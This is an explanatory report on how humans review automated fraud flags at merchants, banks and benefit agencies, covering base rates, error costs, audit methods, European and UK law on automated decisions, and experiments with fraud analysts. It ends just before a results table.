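# Human review of automated fraud flags: how prompts, answer options, snoozing and workload affect the quality of oversight

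## How a flagged transaction reaches a human reviewer

Banks, payment firms, online shops and benefit agencies handle far more transactions and claims than their staff can read, so they use software to sort them. When the software finds signs of fraud in a transaction, an account or a claim, it raises a flag, or alert. Some flags lead straight to a refusal. Others go to a human reviewer, often called a fraud analyst or operator, who looks at the evidence and decides what happens to the case.

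*The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model* (Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues, 2021) divides a retail bank's fraud work into four tasks. Software suspends a suspicious operation and raises an alert. Back-office staff investigate the alert and either release the operation or confirm the suspicion. The bank or a legal authority then acts against the suspected fraudster. Specialists later study the fraud that got through and adjust the rules. Investigation is the bottleneck because staff can properly check only a limited number of alerts. Citing an industry survey by the data firm LexisNexis, Nesvijevskaia and colleagues report that manual review accounts for about a quarter of financial firms' fraud costs.

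### One order, from score to chargeback

In an unusually well-documented example, a large online merchant sorted transactions into automatic approval, human review and automatic blocking. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) studied 231,362 of the merchant's transactions from autumn 2019 in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, which does not name the merchant. The data are old for this field, but the basic arrangement is still current. Deng (2026) starts from the same three-way division in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*

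When a customer of this merchant pays by card, a statistical model uses the details of the order to produce a fraud score from 0 to 1000, which expresses how likely fraud is. The merchant has chosen two thresholds, 500 and 617. The system automatically approves orders that score under 500, which make up 82.1% of all transactions, and refuses those above 617, another 3.2%. The remaining orders, about 14.7%, fall into the review band, where scores are too uncertain for an automatic decision, and go to human reviewers. The merchant's own rules also send reviewers some orders with scores outside the band. These orders account for 6.2% of the transactions in the dataset.

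The score ranks orders by risk, but a score of 550 does not mean a 55% chance of fraud. Only 15% of the orders in the merchant's review band were fraudulent. Someone has to check real outcomes to find out how likely fraud is at a given score.

Stripe, a payment company, scores a payment by weighing over 1,000 characteristics in less than 100 milliseconds, according to an engineer's account, *How we built it*. If the headphones order scores 550, it joins a queue. The reviewer who opens it sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the type of browser and device, the location suggested by the buyer's internet address, and the history of the card or account. (The same merchant's analysts took part in two experiments on how the contents of this screen affect decisions.) The reviewer can approve the order, reject it, or escalate it to a more senior analyst, who may do further research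 or ask the customer whether the purchase is theirs. Amarasinghe and colleagues count ten minutes for this and assume that the senior analyst gets the answer right.

Human investigators retrieve the relevant data, look for anomalies and patterns, and document a chain of reasoning that supports their verdict, according to *FAA Framework* (2025). The paper describes an attempt to automate much of card-fraud investigation with a large language model.

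If the reviewer approves the order and the card turns out to be stolen, its owner will probably notice the charge and dispute it. The card system then takes the money back from the merchant, which is called a chargeback. The merchant loses the headphones and also pays a surcharge, and a high fraud rate can bring penalties from card processors. If the reviewer rejects the order and the customer was genuine, the outcome is less definite, since the customer may try another card, shop elsewhere or complain.

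Two kinds of error are possible. A false alarm is a legitimate case that the system flags, and it does real damage if the reviewer, or the system alone, then refuses it. Missed fraud is a fraudulent case that the system or the reviewer lets through. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the cost of each error from the merchant's data and conversations with its analysts. They set the cost of missed fraud at three times the order's value. For a wrongful refusal, they assumed a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, whose future purchases they valued at three times the order. The estimated cost of a wrongful refusal is therefore 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the order's value.

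By these rough weights, a reviewer who could only approve or refuse would do better to refuse once the chance of fraud passed 0.8 / (3 + 0.8), about 21%. The average chance of fraud in the review band is 15%, so a reviewer who knew only that the system had put an order in the band would do better to approve it, even though a missed fraud costs almost four times as much as a wrongful refusal.

### Why most flags are false alarms

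A group's base rate is the share of its cases that really are fraud. In payments it is tiny. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, published jointly by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, fraud made up 0.015% of the number of payments with European cards in 2024. The rate was 0.068% for remote card payments, which are mostly online, and 0.002% for credit transfers, the ordinary payments from one bank account to another. Stripe puts fraud in online payments at about 1 in 1,000.

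Take one million payments at that last rate. There are 1,000 frauds and 999,000 legitimate payments. Suppose, for illustration, that a system flags 80% of the frauds and just 1% of the legitimate payments. It raises 800 correct flags and 9,990 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags point to fraud. The system treated 99 out of 100 legitimate payments correctly, and still more than nine flags in ten are wrong, because there were so many legitimate payments to be wrong about. In general:

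share of flags that are fraud = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, r the share of frauds that the system flags, and f the share of legitimate cases that it flags. If b were 0.002%, the European rate for credit transfers, about one in 600 of the same system's flags would be correct. Lowering f raises that share a great deal. Stripe reports that it wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. If f were 0.1%, with b at 1 in 1,000 and r at 80% as before, about 44% of flags would be correct. In practice r would probably fall too, since a system that flags fewer cases also misses more fraud.

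The merchant's 15% looks high against these figures because the system approves low-risk orders automatically, leaving a group in which fraud is much more common than in the traffic as a whole. Even so, 85 of every 100 orders in the band were legitimate, so a reviewer who approved every one without looking would be right 85% of the time. The proportion of fraud in a sample can change the reviewer's task. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had earlier given the same merchant's analysts a sample that was half fraud, a proportion they would not see at work.

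Merchants elsewhere seem to decline a similar share of the orders their staff review. In the survey behind Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments and Fraud Report* (2026), merchants declined 18% of the orders they screened by hand, but nobody knows how many of the declined orders were fraudulent.

### What reviewers never see

A reviewer can overrule a flag but cannot catch a fraud that the system never flagged, because that order never enters the queue. Of every 10,000 orders at the merchant, about 8,210 score low enough for automatic approval and about 1,470 fall in the review band, where some 220 are fraudulent. If 1% of the low-scoring orders were also fraudulent (an illustrative figure), another 82 frauds would go through even if the reviewers made no mistakes. At the other end of the scale, the system can turn away a genuine customer with a score of 650 without anyone reviewing the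 order.

Investigators' capacity often determines how high a transaction must score to be reviewed. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that raises a small fixed number of alerts a day, and investigators check only those. If the number is 100, the transaction with the 101st highest score is not investigated, however suspicious it is.

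Card payments are usually checked for fraud twice. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) explain that the first check, made during the payment, takes about a tenth of a second and uses simple rules and models. It is also tuned to avoid blocking genuine payments, so it misses a large part of the fraud. A slower check then examines completed payments with more context and sends alerts to human investigators, who block the card if they confirm the fraud. This limits further losses, but the first fraudulent payment has already gone through.

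The share of online orders that merchants screen by hand fell from 25% in 2024 to 21% in 2026, according to Visa. When people check a smaller share of orders, more decisions depend on the fraud score and the thresholds.

### True answers come late or never

Whether a completed card payment was fraudulent is usually learned from the cardholder, and this takes time. Nguyen and colleagues used data from a large payment company to measure the time between the first fraud on a card and when the card was blocked. Only 1% of the defrauded cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day. Most took up to a week or ten days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the interval between a decision and finding out whether it was correct the blind period, during which nobody can reliably measure the system's performance.

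Cardholders differ in their habits, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out, and some rarely check their statements. If a fraud isn't flagged and the cardholder misses it, it is recorded as a legitimate payment.

The delay also distorts the count of false alarms. In one case from *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a detection method flagged accounts that were not on the list of known fraudsters, so the flags looked like false alarms. Many of these accounts were banned in later fraud cases. Until then, a reviewer who dismissed one of those flags would have appeared correct.

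Refused transactions are a harder problem because a payment that never happens cannot lead to a chargeback, which would be evidence of fraud. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model at the online marketplace eBay on 2.06 million approved transactions with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked ones with unknown outcomes. They note that a model trained only on approved transactions learns from a narrower and less risky set of payments than it will be used on.

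People are probably affected in much the same way. A reviewer who approves a fraud may learn of it weeks later through a chargeback, but will often hear nothing after refusing a genuine customer. The merchant's analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that in their daily work they receive periodic feedback, including examples of cases they got wrong. For refusals, there is little to base such feedback on besides complaints and the findings of any further inquiry. This lack of evidence is also a reason to treat merchants' own figures for false alarms with caution. About two thirds of merchants in Visa's survey estimated their rate at between 2% and 10% of orders.

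The known remedy is to add some randomness to how cases are handled. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat described how Stripe randomly let through some payments that its model would otherwise have stopped, so that it could see whether they were fraudulent. Deng proposes random audits, in which reviewers check a random sample of the cases that the system would have decided alone. The first method lets some probable fraud through, and the second uses reviewers' time on cases that mostly need no review. Deng also shows that, without some assumption about how quickly fraud changes, any record of past audits is compatible both with today's automatic decisions all being correct and with their all being wrong.

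### Transfers, money laundering and benefits

Reviewing bank transfers can be quite different from reviewing card payments, because the main difficulty is time. Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, settles a transfer within seconds, and the sending bank cannot reverse it. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 the official recovery procedure returned about 9% of the value that banks accepted as wrongly taken. The bank's analysts therefore have to act before settlement, and the legal limit on holding a payment gives them only minutes.

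Customers also bear a larger share of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers, about 85% across Europe in 2024 against 38% for cards, according to EBA and ECB figures. More than half of the value of fraudulent transfers came from payers whom fraudsters had manipulated into sending the money. In Britain, victims lost £316 million to such scams in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). A phone call to the customer can settle a doubt about a stolen card, but it is weaker evidence in these cases because a deceived customer may sincerely confirm the payment.

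Money-laundering alerts concern customers who may themselves be the criminals. Specialist staff at the bank generally have days or weeks to review an alert, and they may then send a report to a public authority. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues note that the French authority, Tracfin, expects a reasoned case. A false alarm puts an innocent customer under suspicion. When the bank misses a case, the harm falls mostly on the victims of the underlying crime and on the public, and the bank may never learn of its mistake.

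In benefit fraud, the system usually flags a claim or a claimant, and a caseworker at a public agency reviews the flag. The caseworker seldom has to stop a payment within seconds, so they can ask for documents and wait for them. Missed fraud costs public money, but a false alarm can take away the income a household lives on. If the agency suspends payment during the inquiry, the household starts losing that income before anyone has decided the case.

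## What counts as good oversight of a fraud flag

Oversight of fraud flags is good when reviewers can tell right flags (the case is fraud) from wrong ones (false alarms) at an acceptable cost. Reviewers uphold a flag when they treat the case as fraud, for instance by refusing the order, and overturn it when they let the case go ahead.

The definition includes cost because almost any reviewer could sort flags well with unlimited time. At the merchant that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, about 1,470 of every 10,000 orders fall in the review band. If the first reviewer escalated all of them and a senior analyst spent the assumed ten minutes on each, the merchant would decide nearly every order correctly but pay for about 245 hours of senior analysts' time.

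### A reviewer who upholds 97% of flags

Suppose a reviewer upholds 970 of 1,000 flags. If 970 flags were right, the reviewer may have stopped every fraud and released all 30 genuine customers. If only 150 were right, the same proportion as in the merchant's review band, the reviewer refused at least 820 of the 850 genuine customers. That is almost the same result as upholding every flag, however carefully the reviewer read each case.

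In general, if a share p of the flags is right and the reviewer upholds a larger share u, the reviewer must be upholding at least this share of the wrong flags:

(u − p) / (1 − p)

With p at 0.15 and u at 0.97, the result is 0.82 / 0.85, or about 96%.

Even when most flags are right, a high uphold rate doesn't show that a reviewer is judging them well. In the example of 1,000 flags, 970 of them right, a reviewer who overturned 30 without looking would also have a 97% uphold rate, but would on average release 29 frauds and one genuine customer. To tell this reviewer from the perfect sorter, a manager needs two figures: the share of right flags upheld and the share of wrong flags upheld. The perfect sorter upholds 100% of the right flags and none of the wrong ones, while the reviewer who doesn't look upholds, on average, 97% of both. When the two shares are equal, the reviewer's decisions add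 no information to the flags, whatever the uphold rate.

How much a good reviewer can contribute depends on how accurate the automated flags are. If 970 of 1,000 flags are right, even a perfect reviewer can clear only 30 wrongly flagged customers, compared with 850 if only 150 flags are right.

### Accuracy, speed and confidence

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. It is easy to calculate once the true answers are known, but a reviewer who catches no fraud can still score well, as the merchant's review band showed. Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, so a missed $20 fraud counts as much as a missed $2,000 one.

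Speed matters because review takes time, but it is a poor measure of how well the reviewer sorts cases. A decision in 20 seconds may come from an expert who recognises a pattern or from someone clicking through the queue. Confidence is only the reviewer's own estimate of whether they are right. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that when the merchant's analysts could see the fraud score, their accuracy, speed and confidence all rose, but the money lost through their errors did not change significantly.

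The acceptable cost also changes during the year. In interviews after the experiment, the analysts said that managers often tell them what to aim for, and that the expected pace can differ between Black Friday and an ordinary week. A reviewer who releases more doubtful orders in late November may be following instructions, so it would be unfair to compare that reviewer's error rate with the figure for March without knowing what the instructions were.

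### Percent Dollar Regret

Amarasinghe and colleagues wanted a measure that reflected what errors cost the merchant, so they devised Percent Dollar Regret. It is the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of the revenue the merchant would have earned if the reviewer had decided every case correctly:

regret = (sum over wrongly refused orders of (β + δ × λ) × v + sum over missed frauds of α × v) / (sum over all legitimate orders of (1 + λ) × v)

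Here v is the value of an order in dollars, and the other letters are coefficients.

- λ is the customer's future business, as a multiple of the present order. Customers came back 2.3 times on average within a year, and the researchers set λ at 3 to allow for several years. A correctly approved order is therefore worth 1 + 3 = 4 times its value.
- β is the chance that a wrongly refused customer abandons the purchase. The data did not show how many such customers paid with another card, so the researchers treated the two outcomes as equally likely and set β at 0.5.
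- δ is the chance that the customer never returns. The merchant was confident of keeping its customers, so δ is 0.1. With these values β + δ × λ is 0.8, the merchant's cost of a wrong refusal.
- α is the cost of a missed fraud, three times the order's value. It allows for the risk that fraudsters learn that the shop is lax, as well as for the more immediate losses.

The paper's appendix gives α as −3 and describes it as a penalty of three times the transaction value. The minus sign is right when calculating revenue, because a missed fraud reduces it. But regret adds up losses, so α should be +3 in the formula above; with −3, missing a fraud would improve the reviewer's result.

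A correctly refused fraud brings in nothing and costs nothing, so it doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose a merchant receives ten orders: eight legitimate ones of $100 each, one fraud of $100 and one fraud of $1,000. Perfect decisions would earn the merchant 8 × $100 × 4 = $3,200, counting future business. The table shows the results of five ways of handling these orders.

| The reviewer's decisions | Accuracy | Loss | Regret |
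|---|---|---|---|
| Misses only the $100 fraud | 90% | $300 | 9.4% |
| Misses only the $1,000 fraud | 90% | $3,000 | 93.8% |
| Refuses one legitimate order, otherwise correct | 90% | $80 | 2.5% |
| Approves all ten | 80% | $3,300 | 103.1% |
| Refuses all ten | 20% | $640 | 20.0% |

Each of the first three rows contains a single error, so accuracy is 90% in all three, but regret ranges from 2.5% to almost 94%. The last two rows rank in opposite order on the two measures. Approving everything is right four times out of five, but regret exceeds 100% because the losses are greater than what the genuine customers would bring in. Refusing everything loses much less, even though it is wrong four times out of five.

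Regret is easier to interpret when compared with the result of not reviewing the orders at all. In a band where 15% of orders are fraudulent, and where fraudulent and legitimate orders have the same average value, approving everything gives a regret of (0.15 × 3) / (0.85 × 4), about 13%. Refusing everything gives 20%. A reviewer with a regret of 15% would therefore be doing worse than if they had approved every order.

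One very large fraud can dominate the measure in a small sample, as it does in the table. Escalated cases also count as correct, so a team could bring its regret close to zero by escalating everything. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also report decision time, adding ten minutes for each escalation.

The coefficients are also rough, and they describe one confident merchant. If every wrongly refused buyer gave up the purchase and half never came back, a wrong refusal would cost 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 times the order's value, and refusing all ten orders in the example would raise the regret from 20% to 62.5%.

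More seriously, the formula counts only the merchant's losses, not the refused customer's embarrassment or inconvenience. This may be tolerable for an online shop, but a benefit agency using the same approach would have to put a monetary value on the harm to a household of going without income for a month, and it could not get that figure from its own accounts.

### Measuring reviewers when the true answers are missing

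Calculating regret, accuracy and the two uphold shares requires knowing which cases were fraud. Chargebacks and complaints reveal this for only some cases, so an organisation that wants to measure its reviewers has to determine it for others itself.

The most direct way to check reviewers' decisions is a random audit. An auditor randomly selects cases that reviewers have already decided and investigates them much more thoroughly than the queue allows, perhaps by phoning the customer. The sample has to include both approved and refused cases, because auditing only approvals can reveal missed fraud but not wrongful refusals. If the auditor instead picks cases that look odd, the error rate among them will be a poor estimate of the error rate among the rest.

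Audits take a lot of cases to prove a low error rate. Deng gives the arithmetic for the most favourable result, in which the audit finds no errors at all:

n = log(δ) / log(1 − α), rounded up

In this formula, α is the highest error rate the organisation will accept, and δ is the risk it will accept of passing a process whose error rate is higher than that. (These are not the α and δ in Percent Dollar Regret.) To show that the error rate is below 2%, with δ at 5%, an auditor needs 149 cases without an error. For a limit of 0.1%, the auditor needs 2,995. If the sample contains an error, the auditor needs a larger sample.

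Planted test cases give answers sooner. A supervisor puts cases with known outcomes into the ordinary queue, without marking them, and compares the reviewer's decisions with the truth. Both frauds and legitimate cases are necessary, since a reviewer who refuses everything would pass a test made up of frauds. (Some organisations also plant cases to keep reviewers alert, which is a different purpose.)

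Tests of reviewers are hard to make realistic. Somebody has already detected the known frauds, so they are probably easier to spot than the ones that get through. Reviewers may recognise an old case from its dates. A batch with too many frauds changes what reviewers expect. Even reviewers who treat test cases as real may have more time for them than usual. One of the analysts who reviewed historical orders for Amarasinghe and colleagues found it much less stressful than live review, because there were far fewer transactions to get through in the time.

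Small samples also make it hard for a manager to compare individual reviewers. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted frauds, the observed rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Another reviewer who catches 13 of the 20 might be just as good.

Double review can reveal errors even when the correct decisions aren't known. Two reviewers decide the same case separately, and if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If each errs in 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in 18% of cases and both be wrong in 1%. A supervisor can investigate the disagreements, where errors are much more common than in the queue as a whole.

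The two reviewers' errors are likely to be related, though, because both see the same evidence and usually the same fraud score. If both simply follow the score, a double review will show perfect consistency however often the score is wrong. Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second removes one source of shared error. Hiding the score from one of them would remove another, but it would also mean testing that reviewer under unusual conditions.

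None of the three methods gives a complete answer, but they miss different problems. Planted cases can show that two reviewers who always agree are both missing a known type of fraud. Random audits can find a new type that nobody knew to plant.

### Audits as a condition for automation

An organisation can use the same audits to decide which cases need a reviewer. In August 2026 Deng proposed a framework that lets software decide a group of cases alone only while recent audits support doing so.

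The organisation first sets a limit, for example that no more than 2% of automatically approved cases may be fraudulent. Staff check a random sample of all cases, including ones the software would have approved, and record whether each was fraudulent once that is known. For each possible threshold, the framework uses the fraud found in sampled cases below it to calculate the highest statistically plausible fraud rate. It then adds an allowance for the age of the evidence, which is the assumed rate of change multiplied by the average age of the audits. If the total is within the limit, the software may approve cases below that threshold. Otherwise, they go to reviewers. Automatic blocking must pass a similar test, with a limit on the share of blocked cases that are legitimate.

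In one of the paper's examples, from data on e-commerce payments, staff had 6,643 completed audits of low-scoring payments, on average 15 days old. Of these payments, 85 (1.3%) were fraudulent. The rate could plausibly have been as high as 1.9%, just under the 2% limit, so the software could approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Reviewers had to decide the other 490 and audit 308 of the automatic approvals, so they looked at 798 payments, or 24% of the total. Of the automatic approvals, 41 (about 1.5%) later turned out to be fraudulent.

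Deng tested the framework on three public datasets. The first two columns of results below assume that the risk of fraud does not change between the audits and the present. The last column allows the risk to rise by 2.5% of the limit in each period. A period is a day for the e-commerce data, an hour for the card data and a longer step for the bitcoin data.

| Data | Fraud limit for automatic approval | Decided automatically | Seen by people | Decided automatically, allowing for change |
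|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce payments | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 5.4% |
| European card payments | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 5.4% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 59.5% |

The middle columns add up to more than 100% because people also audit some of the cases that the software decides. These audits make the workload hard to reduce. In a separate comparison on the e-commerce data, people saw 27.0% of payments when they audited 5% at random, 23.2% when they audited 10%, and 37.6% when they audited 30%. The share was lowest at 10% because fewer audits gave too little evidence to automate, while more audits took up the time that automation had saved.

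The last column is probably more informative than the headline rates. Fraudsters adapt, so assuming no change is hard to defend, and even a modest allowance for change left almost nothing automated in both payment datasets. The right allowance can't be determined from the scores, so someone in the organisation has to choose it and justify the choice.

The evidence never justified automatic blocking in either payment dataset, so under the framework's rules every refusal would have needed human review. Many companies, including the online merchant, automatically refuse high-scoring payments. This result suggests that they may have less evidence for the practice than they think.

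The audits and the delays before true answers arrived were simulated, and no analysts took part. A computer picked the cases and revealed the labels already in the dataset, so every simulated auditor was correct, whereas real auditors make mistakes. An organisation can use the framework to see when to stop trusting the software, but the framework sends any doubtful group of cases to reviewers without testing whether they would decide those cases better. The organisation has to test that separately.

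### The legal test of human review

Data protection law sets a different standard, under which a company may have to prove that a person really took part in a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal effects for a person or affect that person about as seriously. Companies may still make such decisions when a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

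Losing a benefit or a livelihood is serious enough to fall under Article 22, but a refused order for headphones probably isn't. The restriction doesn't apply if a company can show that a person made the decision, so disputes tend to be about what that person did. According to European guidelines summarised in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the reviewer must have the authority and the competence to change the decision, and a symbolic gesture is not enough.

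In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 to a credit score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank then refused that person credit. The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score could be an automated decision if the people who receive it nearly always follow it, as the reviewer with the 97% uphold rate does, although the court did not set a percentage.

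In 2021, an Amsterdam court considered the role of human fraud reviewers in a dispute between Uber and four drivers whose accounts it had closed. Uber uses software to look for signs of fraud by drivers. WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)* reports that two employees of Uber's risk team had to agree before the company closed an account. The court accepted this as human involvement.

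The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after the software raised a signal. According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, the court found that Uber had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide. TaxiPoint, a British taxi news site, reported that Uber had also not made the reviewers' qualifications clear.

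The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. Three of the four drivers won their claim for information about how Uber reached its decisions, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The court did not have to decide whether any of the drivers had committed fraud.

The ruling depended on what Uber could prove about its process, so a skilled team that kept no record of its reasoning might well have lost too. Uber's rule that two employees must agree did not change the outcome. The rule would be weak evidence of careful review, since two people who both accept the software's signal will always agree.

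In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, reports a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily blocked drivers on suspicion of fraud. Uber has appealed, and Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company told Reuters its policies include human reviews. If the decision stands, a company won't be able to use a later review to excuse an automatic block that has already stopped someone's income.

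The Dutch authority had gone further in draft guidance in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The draft would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use it when the case calls for it. The second requirement is closest to oversight quality as defined here, because reviewers must recognise wrong flags to meet it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions.

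The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026. They generally allow automated decisions if the company provides safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

In its March 2026 draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data, and have the discretion to alter the decision. The review must come before the company applies the decision to the person, and the company should keep a record of what the reviewer did. The guidance gives an automatic freeze on a bank account because of possible fraud as an example of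 a decision that can be significant. A bank that freezes first and reviews afterwards would therefore have to treat the freeze itself as automated.

The ICO also considers occasional spot checks insufficient, because the unchecked decisions still have no human involvement. If a company randomly audits 300 of 3,000 cases, it may get excellent evidence about its error rate, but the other 2,700 decisions still legally count as automated.

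A trained reviewer with full authority could read every file, record the reasons and still uphold 96% of the false alarms. On paper, this reviewer would meet most of the ICO's criteria. An inspector would need audits or planted cases to discover that the reviews were correcting very few false alarms.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must build them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong.

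Most payment fraud systems fall outside Article 14. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for those that detect financial fraud. That exception does not cover the systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, or those that make decisions about ending working relationships, which are also on the high-risk list. A benefit agency's fraud software, or software like Uber's, could therefore fall under Article 14.

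The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses on that list.

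## What the reviewer is shown

The decision prompt, the screen that shows a reviewer a flagged case, has three parts: the evidence, the system's assessment and the question. For the headphones order that scored 550, the evidence is the addresses, the device and the card's history. The score is part of the assessment, as are any reasons or written summary that come with it. The question may be just a row of buttons.

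### How each part can help or mislead

Evidence is most useful when the reviewer can compare one piece with another. A delivery address far from the cardholder's home could mean a stolen card or a birthday present, and earlier orders to the same address might show which is more likely. A reviewer who has to open another screen to find those orders may not bother. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara (2024), in *Aiding Humans in Financial Fraud Decision Making*, describe investigators who must piece together alerts, transaction histories, social media and legal documents by hand. They complain that tools for explaining alerts usually cover only one part of this job and so add to the information investigators must absorb. They propose a single system for every stage of an investigation but do not test it.

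Missing evidence can also mislead reviewers. A thief's new account and a student's first card both have no history, and the reviewer may see nothing on the screen that distinguishes them.

A fraud score can reflect patterns across thousands of past orders that no reviewer could remember. But the model works largely from the same data that the reviewer sees, so its score is not independent evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that mismatched addresses are twice as common among the frauds in the merchant's review band as among the legitimate orders. A reviewer who starts from the band's 15% fraud rate and notices a mismatch should raise the estimate to about 26%. If the reviewer then sees a score that is high mainly because of the mismatch and treats it as a new sign of equal strength, the mismatch is counted twice and the estimate rises to about 41%.

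Reasons can prevent this mistake by showing which facts the score already includes. But a reviewer can easily take a correct explanation of a high score as proof that the order is fraudulent. A written summary also determines which facts the reviewer reads first, and it may misstate some of them.

The wording of the question matters because "Is this fraud?" and "Should this order go ahead?" can have different right answers. An order with a 30% chance of being fraudulent is probably legitimate, but it should not go ahead, because by the merchant's rough costs refusal is cheaper once the chance passes about 21%. A third wording, "Confirm the system's decision to reject?", brings the system's output back in and makes agreement the easy answer. The two experiments with the merchant's analysts varied the system's output but not the wording of the question.

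### The first experiment: half the orders fraudulent

Jesus and colleagues tested what a fraud score and an explanation of that score each add to the raw data. Three professional analysts, all experienced users of the review system, reviewed 1,300 orders from November 2019 in three stages. They saw only the data for the first 200 orders, the data and the score for the next 200, and the data, score and explanation for the remaining 900. They could accept or decline an order but not escalate it. All the orders came from the review band, and the researchers selected them so that about half were fraudulent.

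Each explanation listed the six facts that had moved the score most, in red if they moved it towards fraud and in green if they moved it away. The researchers compared three common methods of producing these lists, using 300 orders for each. LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of an order and uses the changes in the score to work out which facts matter. SHAP divides the score among the facts using a rule from game theory. TreeInterpreter follows the order through the model's decision trees and records how the estimate changes at each branch.

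| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Share of frauds caught | Share of legitimate orders refused | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

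The analysts were slowest and most accurate with the data alone. When they could also see the score, they spent 15 seconds less on each order, a quarter of their time, but their accuracy fell by 11 percentage points to about chance level. They caught fewer frauds and refused a larger share of genuine customers. With explanations, they recovered much of the lost accuracy, though none of the differences between the explanations and the score alone was statistically significant.

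The fall in accuracy is fairly weak evidence that the score made a difference. If the score had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time (p = 0.08). The result meets the researchers' 10% threshold for significance but not the more usual 5%.

The two samples also differed slightly in how much fraud they contained. The published rates imply 92 frauds among 200 orders in the first stage and 104 among 196 in the second. Analysts who approve most orders, as these did, will make more mistakes on a sample with more fraud, regardless of what the screen shows them. If each sample had been exactly half fraud, the same rates of catching fraud and refusing legitimate customers would have given accuracies of 60.1% and 52.7%, a gap of about seven points instead of eleven.

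All three analysts reviewed the same eighth or so of the orders, so the researchers could measure how often they agreed. Two analysts agreed on 77% of these orders with the data alone and 63% with the score, though a shared score might be expected to increase agreement. Jesus and colleagues suspected that the shared set was too small to be reliable, and the percentages are consistent with only 20 shared orders in each stage.

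The researchers also compared the explanations for the same orders, without involving analysts. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their facts, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5%. So an analyst who is told that an order looks risky because of its delivery address might have been given a different reason if the company had used different explanation software, even with the same score. LIME used 34 of the 111 available facts, and one fact appeared in almost 90% of its explanations, so that fact was little help in telling orders apart. Analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them to decide faster.

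### The second experiment: a realistic share of fraud

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same merchant and three analysts, but made the task more like the analysts' ordinary work. Fraud made up 15% of the orders, as it does in the review band. The analysts could accept, decline or escalate each order, and they decided 500 orders under each of seven conditions. Besides accuracy and time, the researchers calculated regret, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions.

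In one of the two new conditions, the explanation listed facts picked at random from the model's data. In the other, it listed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds on the order's time stamp or whether the price contained a 4, and the software coloured them red or green at random. If real explanations help because of their content, analysts should do worse with these.

The table applies the study's rates to 1,000 reviewed orders, of which 150 are fraudulent and 850 legitimate.

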